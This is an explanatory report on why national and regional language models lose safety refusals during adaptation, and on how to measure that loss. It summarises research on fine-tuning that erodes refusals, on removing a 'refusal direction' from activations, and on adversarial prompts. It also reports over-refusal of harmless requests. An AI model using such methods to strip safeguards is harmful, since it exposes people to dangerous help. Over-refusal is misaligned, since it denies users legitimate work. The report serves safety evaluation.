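# Safety training gaps in national and regional language models

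## How national language models are built and where their refusals come from

A national language model is a large language model that a government, a university or a local company builds for the languages and users of one country. A regional model covers a group of countries. Most developers of these models download an existing model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, and train it further on text in the local language. The downloaded model is the parent model, and the version with further training is the adapted model.

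The companies behind the parent models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is an answer that shows understanding of such a request, such as one for help making a weapon, and declines it. Further training can weaken this behavior even when nobody intends it. But some projects start from a version of the parent that had hardly any refusals, and if their model later complies with a harmful request, it has not lost a behavior the parent had. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the developers built the model.

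### What counts as a national model

Governments and companies mostly call such models "sovereign", without much agreement on what the word means. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, searched academic papers for a definition and found none that everyone accepts. They then read policy reports, industry memos, interviews and accounts of government-backed projects to see how people use the term, and settled on three criteria for their own work:

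1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
2. The training data comes from local sources, or the developers select it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The developers or their backers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centered models.

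Under these criteria, Chae and colleagues count Mistral's models from France and Alibaba's Qwen2 from China as sovereign, along with Typhoon-Llama3-8B from the Thai company SCBX and Nordic-Llama3-8B from the research institute AI Sweden. Typhoon and the Nordic model are both built on Llama 3, and adversarial prompts succeeded against both more often than against Llama 3. The criteria do not depend on which model another was built from, so Qwen can be a Chinese national model and also the base for other countries' models.

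Other developers define the term differently. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on a model with added Welsh, counts any model "developed or adapted under national oversight". *Typhoon-S* (2026), from a Thai team, is stricter and requires control over and understanding of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the data and the training methods. Adapted models rarely meet that standard in full, because the parent model's developers seldom publish all their data.

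The usual reason for these projects is language. A low-resource language has little text and few labeled examples available for training, and Southeast Asia has many such languages. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the region's languages made up less than 0.5 percent of the training data of Llama 2, compared with 13 percent for the first version of SEA-LION, a family of regional models from the publicly funded program AI Singapore. Carnegie counted 35 language models for the region between 2020 and 2024. Their developers mostly adapted existing models because it was cheaper and more convenient.

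### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The saved result is a pretrained checkpoint. It can continue a text, but it has had little or no training to treat a question as a request. Asked how to make a poison, it may produce an answer, a list of similar questions, or a refusal like those found on web pages. Post-training then turns it into an instruction-tuned checkpoint, which follows instructions and normally has safety training as well.

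Companies often release both a base model and a chat model. NVIDIA (2026) offers the "Base" version of its Nemotron 3 Super to "developers and researchers building LLMs". On its page for *nemotron 3 super 120b a12b*, NVIDIA describes the other version as a "general purpose reasoning and chat model".

Most trained refusals come from two steps of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with answers, raising the probability of each token in the answer given the request and the tokens before it. To teach refusals, developers include harmful requests paired with answers that decline. They often also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and pair these with full answers. Without these examples, the model can start to refuse harmless requests, which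 is called over-refusal.

Preference optimization usually follows. Each example now has one request and two answers, and for a harmful request the preferred answer declines while the rejected answer complies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, developers keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference and minimize this quantity:

−log σ( β · [ log( p(A) / p_ref(A) ) − log( p(R) / p_ref(R) ) ] )

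Here A is the preferred answer, R is the rejected one, p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and p_ref is the probability under the frozen copy. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the model raises A's probability, relative to the copy, by more than it raises R's. Supervised fine-tuning only supplies an answer to imitate, while preference pairs also contain a specific bad answer to move away from.

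Safety examples make up a small share of both fine-tuning and preference data. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used the open recipe of the OLMo 3 models. Its fine-tuning set has 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 (about 7 percent) concern safety. The researchers then applied DPO with 270,000 preference pairs, of which 26,000 (about 10 percent) concern safety. A local team that writes its own instruction set without safety examples can end up with a fluent, compliant assistant that has learned no new refusals.

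Pretraining does have some effect on alignment, though. In the same experiments, models whose pretraining text included favorable accounts of AI stayed better aligned than the baselines even after identical post-training. Alignment covers more than refusing harmful requests, so this is only loose evidence about refusals. *Thomson* (2026), which adapts open models to its developers' own written principles, starts from the hypothesis that alignment arises mainly during post-training and that relatively cheap methods can therefore alter it.

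Developers can also add a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe and can block them. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA Guard 8B 2602* (2025) covers eight languages. Refusals are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too, but a guard model protects only the services whose operators install it.

### The routes and what each does to refusals

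Training a model from scratch gives a team the most control but costs the most. *Typhoon-S* cites OLMo 3, which took several months to train on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips and cost $2.75 million. Carnegie lists the first SEA-LION, Vietnam's PhoGPT and Malaysia's MaLLaM as the exceptions in Southeast Asia that were trained from scratch, and Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* adds Malaysia's ILMU, from 2025. Among Arabic models, *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on Qatar's model family, includes ALLaM-7B and Jais 2 in this group. These models have no parent model to inherit refusals from, so their developers have to add them in post-training. PhoGPT's developers pretrained it on 102 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then trained the chat version on a set of instructions and nearly 300,000 conversations. If that chat training data contained no refusals, the chat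 version had little other source for them.

Continued pretraining is cheaper than training from scratch. A team takes another developer's checkpoint and pretrains it further on large amounts of text, with a much larger share in the local languages. Three well-known Southeast Asian families, SEA-LION v3.5, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, were built this way, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). The compute required can be quite small. For the 30-billion-parameter model in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore used 32 chips for less than five days.

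Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *SEA-LION*. For one of their two models, they trained the pretrained Gemma-2-9B checkpoint on 200 billion tokens, 55 percent of them in Southeast Asian languages. That checkpoint did not include Google's instruction training, so the team had to teach the model to follow instructions, and any reliable refusals had to come from that training or a later stage.

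The model could have learned refusals indirectly. Of the 7.3 million instruction pairs in the second round of fine-tuning, 5 million came from the chat models Gemma-2-27B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose answers may include refusals. The team also merged Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B into its own model. The preference stage looks like a weaker source. A stage that a technical report calls "alignment" need not include refusal training, and Ng and colleagues describe the purpose of this one as helpfulness and human preference. They gave priority to scores on a test of multi-turn chat.

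Other teams fine-tune a checkpoint that has already been trained to follow instructions, so they need far fewer examples in the local language. Karnak, an Arabic model from Egypt's Applied Innovation Center, is based on the instruction-following version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Jupiter-N team added Welsh through post-training with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The team also mixed in replayed data so that the model would keep its earlier abilities. Models built this way start with the checkpoint's refusals. The new examples may weaken those refusals, and a team that looks only at language scores will not notice.

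Developers also combine these routes. For their second model, Ng and colleagues applied continued pretraining to an instruction-tuned checkpoint, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they report that it "eroded" the model's ability to follow instructions. The original checkpoint scored 77.0 on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as a word limit. The adapted model scored 62.9 after a first round of repair that had added 3.9 points, so continued pretraining must have left it near 59. IFEval does not measure refusals, but models also learn to refuse in post-training, and ordinary text in the local language does not reinforce that behavior. The team merged the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct back in at two later points, and the final model scored 80.4.

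Merging means combining the weights of several models with the same architecture. In its simplest form, developers take the difference between each fine-tuned model and a shared ancestor, scale the differences, and add them to the ancestor:

merged weights = ancestor + λ₁ · (model 1 − ancestor) + λ₂ · (model 2 − ancestor)

If one of the merged models is a chat model with safety training, the result may keep part of its refusal behavior. How much it keeps depends on the scaling factors λ and on whether the other models shift the same weights in another direction.

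Distillation transfers behavior from a larger teacher model to a smaller student. The student learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text alone. For SEA-LION v4.8, AI Singapore used a version in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it token by token. Training then reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over possible tokens of p_student · log( p_student / p_teacher ). This sum is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low one. If the prompt is a harmful request that the teacher would refuse, a student that begins to comply gets a strong correction within the first few words. But if the prompts include no harmful requests, that correction never occurs, however reliably the teacher would refuse them. The prompts for v4.8 came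 from AI Singapore's general instruction data, and the technical report describes no stage for refusals.

AI Singapore built *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* from Qwen3.6-27B through a workflow that, according to the model card last updated in May 2026, consisted "solely of distillation and model merging". The teacher was the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and the training data covered English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the parent, lists both pretraining and post-training among the parent's training stages, so AI Singapore started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. AI Singapore warns on the card that the model "has not been aligned for safety". That describes AI Singapore's own work, and the weights may well still contain Qwen's refusals. The card does not name the merged models, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the parent's post-training remains.

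### Refusals to lose and refusals to add

The refusals an adapted model inherits depend on which checkpoint its team started from. Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron models exist as both pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints, and the phrase "based on Gemma" does not specify which one a team used. A pretrained checkpoint has few trained refusals. If a model built from one complies with harmful requests, it was probably never trained to decline them, and the team has to add safety training. An instruction-tuned checkpoint already has refusals, which the model can lose during adaptation. The team can compare the adapted model with its parent and try to preserve or restore those refusals.

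Documents from 2026 identify the starting points of four current models.

| Adapted model | Developer | Parent model | Starting checkpoint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT | AI Singapore | Qwen3.6-27B | Instruction-tuned | AI Singapore |
| Nemotron-SEA-LION-v4.8-30B-A3B | AI Singapore | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B | Pretrained | *SEA-LION-v4.8* |
| Fanar-27B | Qatar's Fanar project | Gemma 3 27B | Pretrained | *Fanar 2.0* |
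| Karnak | Applied Innovation Center, Egypt | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Instruction-tuned | *Fanar 2.0* |

The technical report for the larger, 120-billion-parameter SEA-LION v4.8 is inconsistent about the model's starting point. The text gives the chat release of Nemotron 3 Super, while the table of training settings gives the Base version. The developers later merged the chat release into the model, which probably restored some of NVIDIA's post-training. An outsider who found weak refusals in this model could not tell from the report alone whether continued pretraining had weakened them.

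Some national models are adapted from models that were themselves adapted from others. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is built on SEA-LION, according to Fulcrum, and recent versions of SEA-LION are built on foreign models. The original company's refusal training can therefore be weakened in two rounds of adaptation, each by a different team. It may also never have worked well in Indonesian, because an instruction-tuned checkpoint refuses mainly in the languages and on the topics its developer covered. Telling these possibilities apart requires tests, in the language concerned, of both the adapted model and the one it was built on. Such tests produce thousands of answers, so researchers often use another model, called a judge model, to decide whether each answer is a refusal or harmful.

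## How to tell whether an adapted model has kept its safety behavior

An adapted model has kept its safety behavior if it meets two conditions. On the same harmful requests, in the same language, it refuses at least as often as its parent. It also refuses no more harmless requests than the parent does. If R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and O is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, the conditions are:

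R(adapted) ≥ R(parent) and O(adapted) ≤ O(parent)

The comparison has to use the same requests, because test sets differ in difficulty, and the same language, because a model that declines a request in English may carry it out in Thai. Trying each request in several versions also helps. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built harmful requests from templates and filled each template with several terms. A test with one term per template would have missed roughly half of the templates that drew a harmful answer.

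Only real refusals count toward R. If a model misreads a harmful request or replies with garbled text, its answer is unusable and counts as neither a refusal nor compliance.

### Why harmless requests belong in the test

A model that refused everything would meet the first condition, so the test also has to measure over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two English test sets that do this: XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts meant to sound toxic but be harmless. OR-Bench's original tool for detecting refusals works only in English, so the study built new keyword lists for French and German from the models' own answers. When Neuwinger and colleagues had a judge model check OR-Bench prompts, it classed around 20 percent of them as harmful, so the ideal refusal rate on OR-Bench is above zero.

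One method pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has almost the same wording. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with a placeholder, translates the rest, and then fills the placeholder with either a harmful or a harmless term. For example, the blank in "What do I need to make ___ at home?" could be filled with "explosives" or "candles". A model that refuses both versions is probably reacting to the phrasing.

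On translated requests in about 60 languages, the 2025 8-billion-parameter chat version of Apertus, a Swiss model family, complied with 10.1 percent of the harmful requests and refused 10.2 percent of the harmless twins. Version 1.5 complied with 1.9 percent of the harmful requests and refused 25.1 percent of the twins. The newer version is clearly harder to misuse with these requests, but it fails the second condition because its refusal rate on the harmless twins is about 15 points higher. Some of those extra refusals may be defensible. Human raters agreed with 91 percent of the labels on harmful requests but only 65 percent of those on harmless ones. They often disagreed because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them.

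*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) combines the two rates into one score by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones. This works well for ranking methods, but it can hide a failure of the second condition. A parent model that refuses 80 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones scores 70. An adapted model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 20 percent of harmless ones also scores 70, although it refuses twice as many harmless requests as the parent.

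### Four gaps that look alike

The definition compares an adapted model with its parent, so it covers only refusals that the adaptation removed. If the parent was weak, an equally weak adapted model passes. A model that has kept all of its parent's safety behavior can therefore still have three other gaps.

The definition counts refusals lost in adaptation as a safety gap. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the small chat model Gemma-3-1B on 1,000 harmless examples in Portuguese. Its compliance rate on harmful requests in English rose from 30.2 to 72.0 percent. The model could already write English, so it had evidently stopped refusing requests it used to decline. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), warns of the same risk for teams that adapt models to African languages.

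Other models comply with harmful requests because they were never trained to refuse. The pretrained checkpoint of Apertus-8B scored 12.2 on AyaRT, a safety test where lower is better, and the instruction-tuned checkpoint scored 0.7. The cause is harder to identify for the Thai and Nordic models that were easier to attack than Llama 3, because Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either. Some of the refusal behavior that seems to have been lost may never have been in the checkpoints the two teams used.

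A model can also refuse harmful requests in English but comply with them in the local language. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Aziz and colleagues found the same pattern in three other chat models, which on average refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten widely used languages and 43.9 percent in six low-resource languages, including Swahili, Khmer and Burmese. Their study counted only refusals, so part of the drop may come from unusable answers rather than compliance.

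The models often failed to refuse requests even though their internal activations carried the information that the requests were harmful, so poor understanding does not seem to explain all of these failures. Aziz and colleagues took the average difference between the models' activations for harmful and harmless requests in the ten widely used languages, then used it to score requests in the other languages. In most of those languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

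The last gap concerns local harms that neither model was trained to recognize, such as a slur used in one community or a request to praise a little-known extremist group. Neuwinger and colleagues tested this by replacing a general harmful term in a request with a local one and keeping the rest of the wording fixed. Models failed about equally often with both kinds of term, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviors that succeeded with at least one kind succeeded with both. Of the failures that appeared with only one kind, about 45 percent appeared only with the local term. An evaluator who looked only at the average rate would miss this difference, and for most of the leading models, local terms slightly lowered compliance.

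Each gap needs a different comparison:

| Gap | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in adaptation | Parent and adapted model, in the same language | The parent refuses and the adapted model complies |
| Never trained | Parent and adapted model, both in English | Neither refuses reliably |
| Works only in English | English and local versions of a request, on the same model | The model refuses in English and complies in the local language |
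| Local harm | General and local harms, in the same language | The model refuses the general request and complies with the local one |

One model can have several of these gaps. A team might find that its adapted model has lost a third of the parent's English refusals and that the parent refused almost nothing in the local language.

### Unusable answers that pass for safety

Many tests sort answers into just two groups, harmful and not harmful. The second group contains refusals and unusable answers alike, so a model can lose many refusals while its score hardly moves. Suppose a team sends 100 harmful requests to a parent model and to the adapted version, with these invented results:

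| Answer | Parent model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 50 |
| Compliance | 15 | 20 |
| Unusable answer | 5 | 30 |
| "Not harmful" (refusals plus unusable answers) | 85 | 80 |

The "not harmful" score falls by only 5 points while refusals fall by 30, because the adapted model gives 25 more unusable answers. Among usable answers alone, the share of refusals still drops from 84 percent (80 of 95) to 71 percent (50 of 70).

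With 100 requests, the team could easily attribute the 5-point difference to chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100), or about 5.4 points. The drop in refusals is nearly five times its standard error of about 6.4 points. Two teams could therefore use the same data to report either no clear change or a serious loss, depending on which measure they chose.

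*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any further training, on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, with Google's Gemini as the judge. The model's measured refusal rate was 100 percent, but Gemini rated 96.2 percent of those refusals low in quality and only 0.4 percent high.

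Many of the responses counted as refusals did not decline anything. When asked how to steal candles from Bath and Body Works, the model gave a muddled description of the shop. The judge could choose only between "safe" and "unsafe", and its instructions classed harmless information as safe, so the description counted as a refusal. The model and four versions that the researchers trained further all scored 1.000, so the measure could not distinguish between them.

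The model's answers to 200 harmless Hausa prompts confirm that it had trouble with the language. Its helpfulness score was 0.256 out of 1, with half credit for partial answers. When asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet), it answered mostly in Chinese. But its reported rate of false refusals was only 9.6 percent, so someone who saw only the two refusal rates would think the model was excellent.

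The figures for harmless prompts need some caution because the refusal rate and helpfulness score cannot both come from the published rubric. The rubric classes every answer as helpful, partial or refused, so a 9.6 percent refusal rate would imply a helpfulness score of at least 0.452, which is higher than the reported score. The finding about harmful requests does not depend on these figures, but it comes from testing one 7-billion-parameter model with one judge model and no ratings by native speakers.

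Unusable answers also occur in a language pair that the model handles better. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* (Cohere Labs, 2026) reports a volunteer team's tests of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model designed for local communities to fine-tune. The team wrote harmful requests that mix English with Hindi or Romanian within a sentence, as many bilingual people do, and native or near-native speakers checked them. Some answers were in the wrong language, treated the request as a text to translate, or made no sense, and the team put these in a separate category called "confused".

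Before any fine-tuning, about 30 percent of the answers were confused. A binary score would have rated the model 96 percent safe, while its true refusal rate was 66 percent. The team does not claim that the confused answers were dangerous. As models get better at reading mixed language, those answers could turn into refusals or into compliance, and nobody can yet predict which. In the invented example above, the adapted model's compliance rate could likewise end up anywhere from 20 to 50 percent, depending on what its 30 unusable answers become. The Tiny Aya results are preliminary, and the team warns that small changes in the training settings greatly altered its fine-tuning results.

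Model size seems to matter. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests along with a web page that would help carry them out. In one experiment, the models had to answer in the language of the page. An automated audit then sorted the answers that a judge had labeled not harmful. For four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40.0 percent of these answers were real refusals in Chinese and Hindi, and 17.9 percent in Igbo and Swahili. Most of the others either gave the language as the reason for not answering or were unusable. For larger open models and commercial models, real refusals made up 70.4 to 90.9 percent of the audited answers in each language.

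The smaller group includes Llama-3.1-8B, which AI Singapore used as a parent model, so the problem is relevant to national projects. No humans checked the audit's labels, and some vague answers may have been attempts to withhold help. When Nawal and colleagues stopped counting vague answers as failures, the share of failed or deflected answers in Chinese and Hindi fell from 51.5 to 34.5 percent.

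Fine-tuning can also push a model toward unusable answers, which can be mistaken for a safety gain. When Hawkins and colleagues trained the very small Qwen3-0.6B on harmless Hindi examples, its compliance with harmful Hindi requests fell from 42.3 to 4.8 percent. But the model also became less willing or able to carry out harmless requests in English, and the researchers suspect that its general quality had collapsed.

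Harmful answers and answers that don't address the request can increase together. *The Language Barrier* (2024) measured the two separately and found that both were more common in low-resource languages. A binary score combines these effects even though they move it in opposite directions.

### When a model complies because it has become fluent

The definition above can work poorly when successful language training turns unusable answers into usable ones. For example, a parent model that barely knows a language might refuse 10 of 100 harmful requests, comply with 5 and give unusable answers to the other 85. The adapted model, now fluent, might refuse 40, comply with 50 and give unusable answers to 10. It gives ten times as many harmful answers as its parent, but because refusals have gone up, it has kept its safety behavior under the definition as long as over-refusal has not also gone up.

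One can reasonably call this a loss of safety. People who ask for harmful help in this language now get it half the time, and before the adaptation they almost never did. The parent model's poor language skills were an unintended safeguard. The team's training removed it, so the team is responsible for what the released model does.

The new compliance is arguably not a loss, because the parent never declined those requests. It failed to answer them, much as it failed to answer harmless ones. A team that treats the compliance as lost refusals may try to recover refusals the parent never had, when it needs to add them in the local language. If the untuned Hausa model's score of 1.000 were the standard, any later model that learned Hausa and complied with even one harmful request would count as less safe.

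The first answer is more useful for deciding whether the model is fit for release, and the second for judging what the adaptation did to trained refusals, so a team needs to report the compliance rate alongside the two conditions. It can also check how much of any increase in compliance comes from the model understanding requests better. Nawal and colleagues tested understanding by asking models to summarize, in English, the goal of each harmful request. The four smaller models got the goal right for 99.2 percent of English requests but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent of requests in four lower-resource languages.

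They then compared the models' answers to the same requests in English and in those languages, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the models had understood the translated request, the rate of harmful answers was about the same in English (67.9 percent) as in the other languages (71.0 percent). When they had not understood it, the rate fell from 63.8 percent in English to 53.7 percent in the other languages. The lower rate of harm in these languages came mainly from requests the models had misunderstood, although this is a correlation, because the summaries and the answers came from separate runs. A team could still use the same check on a parent model and its adapted version, and compare refusals only on requests that both had understood.

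Testing in English can also help separate lost refusals from new language ability, because a model that was already fluent in English has little ability to gain there. The Gemma model that Hawkins and colleagues trained on Portuguese examples went from 17.7 to 60.3 percent compliance in Portuguese, and its compliance in English more than doubled. Because compliance rose in English too, the Portuguese increase is unlikely to come only from the model getting better at answering in Portuguese. It may combine lost refusals with new ability, and compliance rates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

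## Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful and nothing about safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with two widely used chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained the models on public datasets that developers use to make a model more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Each model went through the data once (one epoch).

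Before and after training, the team sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 rated the harm in every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
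| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, this is an increase from 18 requests to 105. The starting rates differ slightly because the team used a different system prompt (standing instructions to the model) with each dataset. The rate excludes answers rated 4, so it may understate how often the models complied.

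Training on a hundred deliberately harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8 to 91.8 percent. Benign training has a much smaller effect, but a team that uses it has no obvious reason to check for one. In all the benign runs that Qi and colleagues broke down by category, refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests, so a test limited to other topics could miss most of the change.

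### What later studies confirmed and corrected

Other researchers have found the same effect with other models and data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels and computer code. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, with all safety-related questions removed. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset.

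Some of this increase may not have come from lost refusals. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to releases without the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral put on such models. If the team started from pretrained checkpoints, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and part of the increase came from learning to answer questions.

The study's main contribution is to measure how unstable such results are. The team repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random details of training such as the order of the examples. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model complied with 73 percent of the harmful requests and another with 82 percent, a difference of about 40 out of 440 requests, even though both started from the same model and used the same data and settings. Even a single unchanged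 model gave different results when the team repeated the test, because chat models normally choose their words partly at random. A national team that trains one model and tests it once could mistake a difference of this size for damage or a successful repair.

Later work from the same laboratory, at Canada's National Research Council, found that benign training does not always make a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained the chat versions of four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five English datasets for five epochs. They then sent each model 1,840 harmful requests. Among models trained on the four datasets with checkable answers, harmful responses usually increased in the first two epochs and then decreased. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models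 were about as safe as before this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average.

Some of the measured change in safety came from errors by the judge model. Two of the datasets taught the models to reply with a single letter or word, and some models began answering harmful requests this way too. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. In the Hausa test described earlier, a judge counted unusable answers as safe, so judge errors can make a model look either more or less safe than it is.

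Fine-tuning through a company's own service does not always weaken refusals. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, the model complied with fewer harmful requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards. A team that downloads an open model and trains it on its own computers does not get such safeguards.

### The refusal direction

Inside a language model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation with 4,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and a difference between two points is then a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

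r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Researchers tested chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When they removed the part of the models' activations that lies along one particular direction, the models stopped refusing many of the requests and gave unsafe answers. When they added that direction to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those. Refusal took thousands of training examples to teach, and it therefore depends on a small part of the model's internal state.

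Later work complicates this result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on behavior. The researchers attribute this to a core that all the kinds share. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two other findings. One group found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another found separate directions for detecting harm and for refusing, so a model can detect that a request is harmful and still carry it out.

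### How harmless data can move it

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the answers in the training data become more probable. With u for a request, a for its answer, θ for the original weights and Δθ for the change, training looks for the Δθ that makes this sum small:

−Σ log p( a | u ; θ + Δθ )

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over only the examples in the dataset. If all of them are benign, no term depends on how the model answers a harmful request.

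The model uses the same weights for every request, so a change that helps it answer a cooking question also alters the activations it computes for a request about explosives. Some of these changes may move the activation for the harmful request along the refusal direction, toward the region where the model answers. The training loss doesn't increase when this happens, so training doesn't correct the shift. Over many training steps, such shifts can add up.

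Suppose, as a simplification, that each request gets a score along the refusal direction and that the model refuses whenever the score is above 3. Harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones average 1. If training lowers every score by 2.5, the averages become 2.5 and −1.5. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the model answers most harmful requests because their scores are now below 3.

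This account does not explain what pushes the activations in a harmful direction. Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause could be catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites earlier learning regardless of what the new material contains. Another possibility they suggest is a conflict between helpfulness and safety. Nearly every example in a dataset such as Alpaca pairs a request with a full answer, so training may strengthen a general tendency to answer.

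Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on the questions in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, but replaced the original answers with the model's own. This weakened refusals much less than training on the original answers did, although the training procedure was the same. They conclude that new content or an unfamiliar format causes most of the harm.

A short calculation shows why a model's own answers should be gentle. Each training example pushes the weights in the direction that makes its answer more probable, written ∇ log p(a). If the model draws answers from its own probabilities, the average push is

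Σ p(a) · ∇ log p(a) = Σ ∇p(a) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Training therefore begins with no systematic push in any direction. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, since it removes the push toward answering along with everything else. For national projects it is discouraging either way. Text in a language that the parent barely knows is about as new to the model as training data can be.

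Safety behavior may also survive fine-tuning better if a model learns it early. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models given safety material during pretraining with models given it only in instruction training. All of them resisted harmful requests at first. After further training on school mathematics, the models with early safety material were only slightly easier to attack, while the others lost more of their resistance. Teams that adapt someone else's model can't change its pretraining, but they can consider it when choosing a parent model.

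### What remains when refusals disappear

In the simplified example, a model stopped refusing while its scores still separated harmful from harmless requests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found something similar in six real chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on small sets of deliberately harmful examples, which push a model away from refusing more strongly than benign data does. After training on 100 examples, the models almost never refused.

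Before this training, the team built a simple classifier that scores a request's harmfulness from the model's activations, and they later applied it unchanged to the damaged models. At the layers they checked, a harmful request still scored higher than a harmless one 75 to 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the scores had shifted, and with the original cutoff the classifier was at most 60 percent accurate in 49 of 72 measurements. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew.

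The team then repeated the comparison on three pretrained checkpoints that some of these chat models were built from. The checkpoints had no safety training, yet their activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as the chat models' did. This ability evidently comes from pretraining, and post-training connects it to refusal. A national model built from a pretrained checkpoint may therefore recognize harmful requests without having learned to refuse them. This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that chat models often detected harmful requests in low-resource languages but did not refuse them.

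Lee and colleagues also restored refusals temporarily by replacing a damaged model's activations at one layer with those of the undamaged model, but this worked only from a certain depth onward. They then locked the layers up to that depth and repeated the harmful training. With 100 harmful examples, refusals still fell to almost nothing in all six models, because training changed the remaining layers instead.

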